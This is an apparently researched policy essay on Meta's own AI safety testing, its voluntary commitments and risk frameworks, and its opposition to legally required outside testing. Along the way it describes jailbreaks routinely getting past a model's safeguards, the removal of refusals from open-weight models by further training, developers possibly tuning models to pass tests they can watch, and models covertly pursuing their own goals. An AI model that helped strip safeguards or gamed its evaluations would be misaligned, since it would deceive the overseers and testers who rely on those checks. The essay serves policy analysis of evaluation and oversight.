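# Meta's own AI safety testing and voluntary commitments as a substitute for required outside testing

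## What testing before release is, and what a substitute for independent testing would have to do

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is also a large developer of AI models. It tests its models for dangers before releasing them, and it has made public promises to governments about how it will test them. In the United States and Europe, Meta has argued that these tests and promises make legally required testing unnecessary, or even harmful. Whether Meta is right depends on what the tests can find, who runs them, and what an outside tester adds that the company's own staff cannot.

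### What the tests measure

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence institute RUSI, gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples. Newer models had overtaken all three by the end of that year.

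Unlike the maker of a kettle, the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know in advance everything people will do with it. A model that can help a student with organic chemistry may also be able to help somebody make a nerve agent. A model can acquire that ability in training without any engineer intending it, so the developer has to test for it.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model without safeguards could help cause large-scale harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Testers therefore want a version without its mitigations, the safeguards (refusal training, filters, restricted access) that a developer adds to lower the risk. A separate test is needed to measure whether those safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them, because a model's capacity for harm doesn't determine how well it is guarded.

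Testers can often avoid dangerous material. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's testing institute, explained that they can ask about a harmless virus instead. A model that gives good, detailed advice on growing a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

Three methods do most of the work.

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Imagine 200 questions that each describe a failed virology experiment and offer four possible causes. A model that picks the right cause 130 times scores 65%, and the tester can set that beside the score of trained virologists. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but a score is some way from knowing what a person could do with the answers.
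- In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model cause harm, so as to find its weaknesses before others do. When the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's model Claude, they found that jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards) routinely worked, as TIME reported. Red teaming yields a list of holes, and the length of the list depends a good deal on the skill and patience of the attackers.
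- An uplift study measures how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other tools they could use. Suppose 40 biology students have to plan the growth of a harmless virus. Half of them have the internet, and half have the internet and the model. Twelve of the 20 with the model produce a workable plan, against nine of the 20 without it.

The uplift in that invented study is 15 percentage points, but the standard error is about 16 points, so chance alone could easily have produced the gap. A developer eager to release its model will read the result as "no significant uplift", while a more worried reader will see a possible 15-point uplift and want a bigger study. There is also no settled way to run such studies. In late November 2026, the US government was still asking for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

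No test of this kind can show that a model is safe. If a red team makes 1,000 attempts and every one fails, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of attempts). That would mean 3,000 successes in a million attempts. This estimate also assumes that real attackers will try the same sorts of things as the red team. Irving told TIME that the science is too weak to rule out all risks, and his institute does not certify models as safe. How much a clean result shows depends on how hard the testers tried to find problems, so it matters who they were and what they hoped to find.

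### Who does the testing

The first testers are the developer's own staff. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that developers test extensively and see more of the system and its context than outsiders do, but warn that commercial pressure and the pace of the work can leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots.

Developers also bring in outside testers. Apollo Research, for example, looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, and METR measures how much substantial work a model can carry out. Independent evaluation needs a body that the developer does not control, which chooses its own tests and may report what it finds. Hurel and colleagues count any organisation distinct from the developer as a third party, but that standard is too loose for independence. If a developer pays a firm, picks the tests and may withhold the report, the firm is helping with in-house evaluation,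 which is testing that the developer designs, runs or pays for, and whose results it decides how to use and publish.

Government institutes come closer to that. The British one grew out of a meeting in May 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree to let his officials test their models before release. Six months later he turned the task force behind the plan into the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. It began with £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, according to TIME. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that it tested between 2023 and 2025.

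The American body sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The government founded it as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as NIST (2024) recounts. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its job is to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and to make voluntary agreements with developers, according to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy. It has since signed up Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release, as Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports. (By November 2026 NIST had begun to write CAISSI, apparently because the federal government now prefers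 "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", a change described by Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.)

Neither institute can make a company hand over a model under these agreements. The agreements rest on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make, and a company can decline, negotiate the terms or stop. The tests of hacking ability that the White House settled on in August 2026 are also voluntary. When Rozen (2026) asked about them for *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, the official did not immediately say how the government would report the results. The White House then kept the whole framework private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

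Mandated testing is testing before release that a law or regulator requires, with consequences for refusing or failing it. The European Commission, for example, can demand assessments before release and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

Mandated testing and independent testing are different things. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the developers do much of that work themselves. Access for independent evaluators is covered by a code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta refused to sign. UK AISI is independent of the companies but has no mandate over them. An argument against mandated testing is therefore not necessarily an argument against independent testing, since a company could oppose any legal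 duty and still give outside testers access.

### Llama, Muse and open weights

Meta has built two families of frontier models. From 2023 it released the Llama models with open weights, meaning it published their numerical parameters. Anyone could download, run and alter a Llama model, and Meta could not recall it.

Meta Superintelligence Labs, a newer division under Alexandr Wang, develops Muse. Meta launched the first Muse model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, and kept it closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the earlier strategy. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), said only that the company hoped to open-source later versions.

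Meta did so in part. On August 10 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a personal computer, under a permissive licence. On October 15 it released Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 of Muse Spark with its weights published (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). That model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two desktop computers. Meta kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Kitson reports Wang's explanation that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology.

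Testing before release matters more when a developer releases a model's weights, because it can't patch, monitor or switch off the copies people download, or ban the people who misuse them, as it could with a closed model. The developer's filters don't come with the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Testing the model with its safeguards in place is therefore a poor guide to what people could do with it. Testers should remove the safeguards, as an attacker would, and then measure what the model can do.

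Meta recognises part of this. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be open, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. Meta published results alongside the weights and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Releasing the model before the full report matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because Meta can't recall the weights if someone finds a gap in the report.

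Open weights help outside testers, who can download the model and examine all of it without anyone's permission. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Such evaluations can warn users and inform the next release, but nobody can recall weights that have already been released.

### Five questions for any testing arrangement

To replace independent testing, in-house testing has to give outsiders comparable grounds for confidence. Five questions help determine whether it does, since calling a test "rigorous" or "external" is not enough to show it.

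1. Who chooses the tests? Whoever picks the dangers to look for also picks, without necessarily meaning to, the dangers to miss. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, itself lists the use of independent methods among the reasons to have outside assessors, according to Hurel and colleagues.

2. Which version of the model do the testers get, and with what access? They may have an early version or the final one, with safeguards or without. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access (send prompts, read answers), grey-box access (some view of the internals, or the ability to train the model further) and white-box access (everything, weights included). The British government at first asked for weights. The companies refused, and it settled for testing models on the companies' own computers, on condition that they kept no logs. Some researchers had worried, TIME reported, that a company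 able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them.

3. Who sees the results? Independence is no guarantee of publicity. As of January 2025 UK AISI often kept its findings to itself, and also whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

4. What follows from a bad result? It might be a delay, a fix, a fine or nothing. Under a voluntary arrangement the developer decides, and the tester has a reason to stay on good terms. Irving admitted as much to TIME: such a relationship is hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime".

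5. Who checks that promises were kept? A company may promise to test every major model and to hold back any that crosses a risk threshold, a level of danger that it defined in advance. To know whether it did, someone outside has to see when the tests took place, what they found and who signed the release.

A hypothetical case shows how much the answers can differ. A developer called Orrin plans to release a model with open weights. It has promised not to release any model that scores above 50% on a 300-question test about dangerous biology. Its staff test the finished product with refusals switched on and count each refusal as a wrong answer. The model refuses 210 questions and gets 66 of the other 90 right. Its score is therefore 22%, and Orrin announces that the model met its safety threshold.

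An independent institute runs the same 300 questions on the same model, but first trains away its refusals, as anyone who downloads it could. The model now gets 183 right, or 61%. Both sides reported their results accurately, but Orrin tested its product with the refusals in place, so only the institute's result is relevant to the risk of the open weights Orrin was about to release.

What happens next depends on the last three questions. If Orrin's staff had found the 61% themselves, they would have reported it to a manager with a launch date, who might have decided that the threshold was meant only for the finished product. Perhaps that is a fair reading of the promise, but no outsider would know about the decision. The institute can publish its figure if its agreement with Orrin allows that, and Orrin must then at least explain itself. Orrin could still release the model, though, because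 only a regulator could stop it.

In the reverse case, the institute gets five days and a chat window and reports 25%, while Orrin's staff spend three months with the weights and find the 61%. The institute's independence adds very little here, and a developer that published the higher figure and held the model back would have served the public better than the outside tester did.

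## Meta's argument against required testing

Only a regulator could have stopped Orrin's release. Meta has resisted several proposals to give public bodies a part in such decisions, and it has explained why mainly in three texts: a 2024 letter about a California bill, a July 2025 statement refusing to sign a European code, and *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on August 10, 2026. The essay gives the fullest explanation, but its case against required testing is scattered among discussions of jobs, data centres and privacy.

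Meta's argument is roughly that required review delays releases, and that leads in AI are so short that even a month's delay could let foreign developers get ahead. Meta also argues that open models become safer because many people inspect them, and that the larger danger is a powerful model that only a few people control. It concludes that developers should show their models to the government early and work with it on problems, without a fixed procedure that every model must go through. In its letter on the California bill, Meta also makes an older argument, that nobody yet knows how to write the standards such a law would enforce.

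### The California bill and the European code

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. In its final form, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test whether the model could help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, and be able to shut down copies they controlled. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and, from 2026, required them to hire an outside auditor every year. Developers wouldn't have needed the state's approval before release, but the attorney general could have sued them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

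Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote Wiener a five-page letter against the bill. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman shared the aim of safe development but objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".

The complaint about standards had support outside the industry. In a letter to the speaker of the state assembly, House Science Committee Democrats called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill "significantly underdeveloped". The complaint remained fairly sound in November 2026, when NIST was still drafting its guide to uplift studies.

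But the same immaturity affects Meta's own tests. If nobody knows how to measure a danger well enough to write a law about it, a company's announcement that its model passed doesn't deserve much confidence either. A company can change its tests within a week and a legislature can't, which would give Meta a good argument against a law that prescribed particular tests. But SB 1047 mostly let each developer write its own protocol and then had someone else check it.

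Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) also shared Meta's concern about open source. They supported the bill's goals but wanted changes so that it would not harm open-source developers, and they quoted Wiener's praise of open source as a driver of security. Developers' inability to control downloaded copies of a model is a real difficulty, but it gives them more reason to test what the model could do before releasing it.

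The bill also protected employees who reported dangerous practices. The Markup (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about those protections in their long letters to lawmakers. The protections may have been among the more useful parts of the bill for anyone who wants to know whether a company kept its testing promises.

The European case is different because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. It gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the riskiest models agree to evaluate them, report the results to the Commission's AI Office, and generally use independent outside evaluators. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find any who are qualified.

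Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and that it would throttle the development and release of frontier models in Europe. A company may reasonably object when officials use a voluntary code to stretch a law, but Kaplan didn't say which measures went too far and never mentioned testing. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security but not the rest, including copyright. Meta could have done the same, but it rejected the whole code, including the provisions on outside evaluators. It still has to comply with the Act.

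### What a month's delay costs

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history. He says rivals copy an innovation within months, and even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". He therefore argues that any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to American leadership. He adds that falling behind would almost certainly threaten national security more, and for longer, than any specific problem along the way.

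If the lead really is two months, a 30-day review would use up half of it and a 45-day review three quarters. Rules can also cost more than time. In a companion letter to Wiener, House Science Committee Democrats warned that companies might simply not release models in California, and gave as an example Meta's decision to keep its advanced multimodal models out of Europe. (It is an awkward example for Meta to rely on, since the decision was its own.)

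But a 45-day review can delay a release by less than 45 days if it overlaps with the developer's own work. Suppose a developer spends six weeks after training on its own safety tests and building the product. If it gives the government the model at the start of that period, the review delays the release by three days. Zuckerberg's own proposal, to give the government unfinished versions of new models, depends on the same overlap.

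A later release also doesn't stop the developer's research, because the company still has the model and can use it to build the next one. The company loses customers and revenue, which matter a great deal to Meta and may matter to the country over time, but losing them is different from losing technical leadership. The country loses even less when the delayed model trails another American one.

Guarding a short lead is also in some tension with publishing weights, because publishing gives foreign developers the model on the day of release. Zuckerberg also defends distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. He answers in the essay that wide distribution is itself a form of leadership. He expects a large part of the world to use open models, and would rather those models came from America and carried democratic values. That's a serious argument for publishing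 weights, but it doesn't show that a few weeks of testing beforehand would make America lose the contest.

Zuckerberg offers no evidence for the figure of a month, and he qualifies the claim in the next paragraph. He allows that when American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking more time over new risks may lead to safer solutions. This concession is sensible, and it makes his argument depend on how large the lead is and whether a particular model deserves the extra time. Under Meta's approach, the developer would largely decide both.

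Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* complains more harshly that, in the essay, the safest possible world is one in which Meta carries out its plans unimpeded. The writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, a Meta competitor. Meta benefits from the argument, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to want better evidence than the essay gives.

### Openness and the fear of concentrated power

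Programmers have long argued that open software is more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws. Zuckerberg extends this argument to AI, reasoning that if defenders everywhere have strong tools, they will repair the world's code faster than attackers can break it. He mentions that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had recently used such models to patch its systems after a security incident.

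The analogy is only partly right. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to find a faulty line, and releasing a corrected model doesn't fix the copies people already have. Open release does let many more people test a model, but only after the weights are out. Meta also keeps its most advanced models closed, including Muse Wonder, so they don't get the public inspection that is supposed to make models safer. That makes the case for outside testers stronger for those models.

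Biology, which the essay treats separately, is a harder case for Meta than computer security because no one can send out a patch for the human body. Zuckerberg notes that harmful compounds have been within reach of bad actors for decades and have rarely become a significant problem. He proposes controlling the physical materials and approving new treatments faster, and says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear. Platformer objects that the essay never explains how to recover if the first example is as bad as an engineered pandemic. Waiting for examples is a reasonable policy for harms that start small, but testing before release is meant for harms that might start large.

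Meta's argument rests on Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, published with the essay, he ranked centralization above any of the specific risks that others raise. The essay uses lawyers as an example. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Zuckerberg therefore thinks the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

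Applied to testing, this argument is stronger than it may look. While a model is under review, its developer can use it but the public can't. Officials who can delay a release can also favour one company over another, and a large firm can afford to comply more easily than a small one. A bad licensing system could leave a few approved companies in control of the technology.

The software writer Jeremy Daly objects that the essay poses a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta, when independent audits and liability for harm are also available. An outside tester who can publish a bad result takes some power away from the company that built the model. Zuckerberg accepts that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and he gives Meta's board a role in releases.

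The lawyers also face each other in a courtroom with a judge. With a pathogen, one attacker needs to succeed only once, and everyone else has to be protected. The essay replies that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. This seems plausible for computer networks. For biology, it depends on how quickly people can make and distribute a vaccine, and more computing power helps with only part of that.

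### Cooperation without a timetable

Zuckerberg wants the government involved. Meta's essay recommends "close proactive collaboration" instead of "a rigid process and review timeline that is followed in all cases". Labs would share unfinished models and lend technical staff to help the government find and fix weaknesses in critical systems.

A fixed period of forty-five days is too long for a minor update and may be far too short for a model with a new and dangerous ability. Officials who see a model during training can also start fixing problems months earlier than those who first see it at the end.

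The essay's weakness is that it gives the government no power to hold a model back when the government and the company disagree. Zuckerberg speaks of government "use and review", but also of avoiding delays to public access. Officials would mostly be defending the country's systems against whatever the new models can do, which is valuable but different from deciding whether a model is fit to release. A company could do everything the essay recommends and still publish a model over the testers' objections.

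### What Meta has opposed in Washington

Meta's conduct gives some idea of how much compulsion it would accept. In May 2026 the White House had prepared an executive order that, according to Semafor, would have created some oversight of powerful new models without a licensing regime. OpenAI supported it. The plan fell through hours before President Trump was due to sign the order. Fortune (2026) attributes this to a last-minute campaign by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and cites press accounts of similar calls from Musk and Zuckerberg.

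It is unclear how much Zuckerberg's call mattered. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). The order Trump did sign, in June, made testing voluntary.

The next proposal came in July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it and have seats on its board, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. White House officials envisaged a similar body that would test advanced models before wide deployment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026) that FINRA has almost no part in approving new investment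 products, so the comparison is loose.

Zuckerberg and Trump discussed the plan by phone in the week of August 17. 张's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting, gives two differing accounts of the call. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person familiar with the call said that Trump had called Zuckerberg, who didn't ask for a change of position and wanted only appointees who shared Trump's views on AI. Meta declined to comment.

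On the second account, Zuckerberg was trying to shape the regulator, which is milder than trying to stop it, though appointees chosen for their dislike of regulation might not test very much. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) described the plan as still alive on September 4, after the call. Two weeks later, Duprey (2026) wrote in *Gang of 3* that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had reportedly persuaded Trump, in separate conversations, to back away from it. They argued that the body would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If that report is right, Zuckerberg was by then against the plan itself.

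The complaint about entrenchment deserves some weight. A testing body that the largest developers pay for and help govern might well suit those developers, and would not clearly count as independent. But Sacks's alternative had the same defect. Sacks compared a government regulator to a motor vehicle office where models would queue for inspection, and preferred voluntary labels like the film industry's age ratings. Neither option put the government in charge, as Constantin (2026) observes in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*; the film-ratings version differed only in being voluntary.

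Platformer, citing the New York Times, reports that Meta has also set up four political action committees to fight state AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Some of that money is for lawmakers who will permit new data centres, so not all of it is about safety rules. Still, Meta is opposing binding state rules while there is no binding federal rule yet.

### Senator Warner's bills

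Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced such a rule in July 2026. His Secure A.I. Development Act would have required developers to give the National Security Agency a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release. The bill's text (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) covers any model that performs very well at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be modified" to do so, a phrase that fits open-weight models. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the fines at $100,000 or more for each day that a non-compliant model stays available. Based on the revenue Duprey reports, Meta took in about $670 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, so the minimum fine would have been a negligible expense.

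According to the law firm King & Spalding, the bill required neither government approval before release nor fixes for the problems testers found. The agency would only have offered guidance. This is close to what Zuckerberg recommended in August, which was to give the government early access and leave the release decision to the company. The main differences are that Warner's version was compulsory and set a date.

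A later Warner bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would have required 45 days' access. On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One objection is weak evidence of how a vote would have gone, and attributing it to Meta would require evidence. Warner promised to keep pushing, but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who appeared with Trump, Zuckerberg and other executives after a White House meeting on AI, promised "steady hands" and no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). The companies' voluntary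 accord with the White House dates from the same month.

In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law requiring outside testing of frontier models. Meta doesn't appear to have responded publicly. The reasoning in Zuckerberg's essay would count against any fixed waiting period in such a law, but it is a much weaker argument against outside testing done while the model is still in training.

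## What Meta has promised governments, from the 2023 White House commitments to the 2026 accord

Meta's case against a legal duty to test rests partly on promises it has already made voluntarily. These appear in four texts: commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, a paper Meta sent the British government that October, the commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the accord Zuckerberg and President Trump signed in September 2026. Their exact wording matters because a company can keep a loosely worded promise while doing very little.

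### The eight promises of July 2023

In the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), Meta and several other developers undertook to:

1. red-team their models, internally and externally, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers;
2. work toward sharing information about dangers with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
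4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what people should not use them for;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build frontier systems that help with problems like cancer and climate change.

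The red-teaming promise covers "all major public releases" of new models within the text's scope. Companies agreed to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; what a model can do with tools, including controlling physical systems; whether it can copy itself; and societal harms such as discrimination. The list was decent for 2023, and it makes it harder for a company to test only for dangers on which it expects good results. But the promise doesn't specify required tests, a pass mark or a minimum level of effort.

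The commitments are even vaguer about outside experts. Companies promised a red-teaming programme that included "drawing on independent domain experts", but they did not define independence. The text does not specify who picks the experts, who pays them, which version of the model they see or whether they may publish. A virologist whom Meta hired for a week to answer its questions would probably count. Such help is useful, but it is still in-house evaluation.

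The promises on publication are firmer. For each significant new release in scope, a company has to report the safety evaluations it ran and the results of its adversarial testing. It may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. This exception is sensible, but the company itself decides when to use it. The promises also set no deadline, so Meta did not clearly conflict with their wording when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open and promised the full evaluation report "soon".

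The White House's introduction is stronger than the numbered promises. It describes a duty to test products before the public gets them, to submit them to external testing and to publish the results. It also calls the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies, for their part, intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. So the text Meta signed treated voluntary promises as a stopgap until there was a law, which makes it awkward to cite them as a reason for not having one. (Signing didn't commit Meta to supporting any particular law, of course.)

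### Which models the 2023 promises covered

Five of the eight promises (those on red teaming, model weights, rewards for finding flaws, watermarks and public reports) apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave the example of models more powerful than every model then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan.

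"Current" could mean as of July 2023, which would keep the bar at about the level of GPT-4, and nearly every later frontier model would clear it. It could also mean as of each release, in which case the bar rises with every new model.

The commitments do not cover Llama 2 on either reading. Meta released it a few days before the White House announced them, and it was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a closer case. If the bar is fixed, the model is probably in scope, because it was somewhat stronger than the GPT-4 of a year earlier. If the bar moves, it is probably out of scope, because OpenAI and Anthropic had by then released better models than GPT-4, and Meta's model roughly matched those.

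Muse Spark, released in April 2026, easily exceeds a fixed threshold for the promises to apply. If the threshold rises with the market, the model would have had to be more powerful overall than Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and every other model available. That is a lot to expect of a new division's first model, and Meta could have argued that the promises didn't apply.

The fixed reading seems better to me​‌

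## Meta's risk thresholds and who applies them: the 2025 framework and its 2026 replacement

Meta promised at the Seoul summit to publish risk thresholds and to hold back any model it could not keep below them. It published the thresholds in February 2025 in its Frontier AI Framework. On April 7, 2026, a day before it launched Muse Spark, it replaced that framework with a longer one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Both documents matter to the case for in-house testing because they set out what Meta will do when one of its own tests goes badly.

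### The 2025 framework, step by step

Meta (2025) built version 1.1 of its first framework around the disasters it wanted to prevent, while some other developers had set limits on capabilities, such as skill at hacking. Meta reasoned that the list of disasters would change more slowly than the technology, and that a capability alone doesn't show that a model could do harm.

The 2025 framework covered only disasters that were plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost with existing tools), and either immediate or beyond remedy. This excluded harms that build up slowly. Six outcomes qualified. Three involved computers: automated break-ins to well-defended corporate networks, automated attacks through unknown flaws in popular software, and scams large enough to do widespread economic damage. The other three involved chemical and biological weapons, and ranged from people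 with little skill obtaining known weapons to experts making new biological ones.

The process then ran as follows.

1. Meta wrote threat scenarios for each outcome. In one, a small group with little or moderate skill learns enough to carry out complex biological work.
2. For each scenario it listed enabling capabilities, which are things a model would have to be good at. For that group they included graduate-level biology and the ability to explain technical material to a non-expert.
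3. Staff tested an early version of the model for those capabilities. If it fell short, training continued. If it did well, they ran deeper tests, which could include an uplift study.
4. Meta assigned the model to one of three risk thresholds, each with an action attached.
5. Managers considered the residual risk (what remained after mitigations) and approved the release, or asked for more tests or more mitigations.

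The thresholds were:

- Moderate: the model gives no significant uplift towards any scenario. Meta may release it.
- High: the model gives significant uplift, but doesn't enable anyone to carry a scenario through. Meta does not release it, limits access to a core research team and tries to bring the risk down to moderate.
- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the deployment it plans. Meta stops development and limits access to a small number of experts.

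The word "uniquely" was important in determining which models counted as critical. Meta explained in its glossary that a model was critical if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a few human experts, could do the same job. On a literal reading of the glossary, such a model would not count as critical.

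The group also objected that Meta's first tests looked for all of a scenario's enabling capabilities, so a model that helped with only one important step could escape further attention. This criticism is fair because a model that lacked one of those capabilities might never get the deeper tests that would have placed it at the high threshold, which Meta designed for such partial help.

A halt in development could also be temporary. Meta would pause work on a critical model, try to mitigate the risk, and look for other barriers between the scenario and the disaster. If it found one, it would add that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and test the model again, and the model could drop from critical to high. If no barrier remained, the halt would last until Meta found adequate mitigations. Meta reasoned that each scenario covered only part of the path to a disaster, so a model that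 completed one had not shown that the disaster could happen. That reasoning is sensible, but it also allowed Meta to decide, after a model had failed a test, that the test had not been decisive.

Version 1.1 of the framework set no fixed pass scores because Meta considered the science too weak to support them. Meta left its experts and senior managers to judge "significant uplift".

The way Meta planned to release a model also affected its testing. Staff equipped the model with tools an attacker might add, and could consider the cost of an attack and the difficulty of getting computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. But the framework included no instruction to retrain a model before an open release, as an attacker could. Meta's list of mitigations also included filtering for misuse, which does little to protect models with open weights.

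### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced version 2 of the framework, described it as "more rigorous", and much of it is. The new version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers more models and risks, gives some numbers and names the people responsible, but it drops the plain promise to stop.

| | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
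|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models that "exceed" the most advanced ones (elsewhere, "match or exceed") | Models likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's own or the most advanced models; models at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found dangerous; models trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control. Nuclear and radiological risks and physical autonomy remain under study |
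| Moderate | No significant uplift: release | Could not substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy |
| High | Significant uplift without enabling a scenario: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute: deploy only with mitigations that bring risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop and deploy only on conditions |
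| Approval of release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Reporting | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release |

The change in the first row closes a gap. Under the 2025 glossary, a Meta model that trailed its rivals was not a frontier model, however much information about pathogens it could provide. Version 2 also covers models deployed only inside Meta.

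The change of standard is smaller than it looks. In its change log, Meta says "substantially contribute" replaces "uniquely enable" at both the high and critical thresholds. But in version 1.1 a model already counted as high if it gave "significant uplift", which is close to the new standard. The new glossary defines a substantial contribution as "a material factor" in an outcome, and the old high threshold would probably have covered many of the same models. The critical threshold changed more, because a model can now reach it during development, before anyone outside Meta has used it. A model can also still reach it under the old "uniquely enable" standard.

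The change in the high threshold's label from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is also smaller than it seems. Version 1.1 already called for Meta to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, and Meta could release moderate-risk models.

In the introduction to version 1.1, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and apply the measures in a table. The matching sentence in version 2 omits the promise to stop, so whether Meta still commits to stopping depends on the table.

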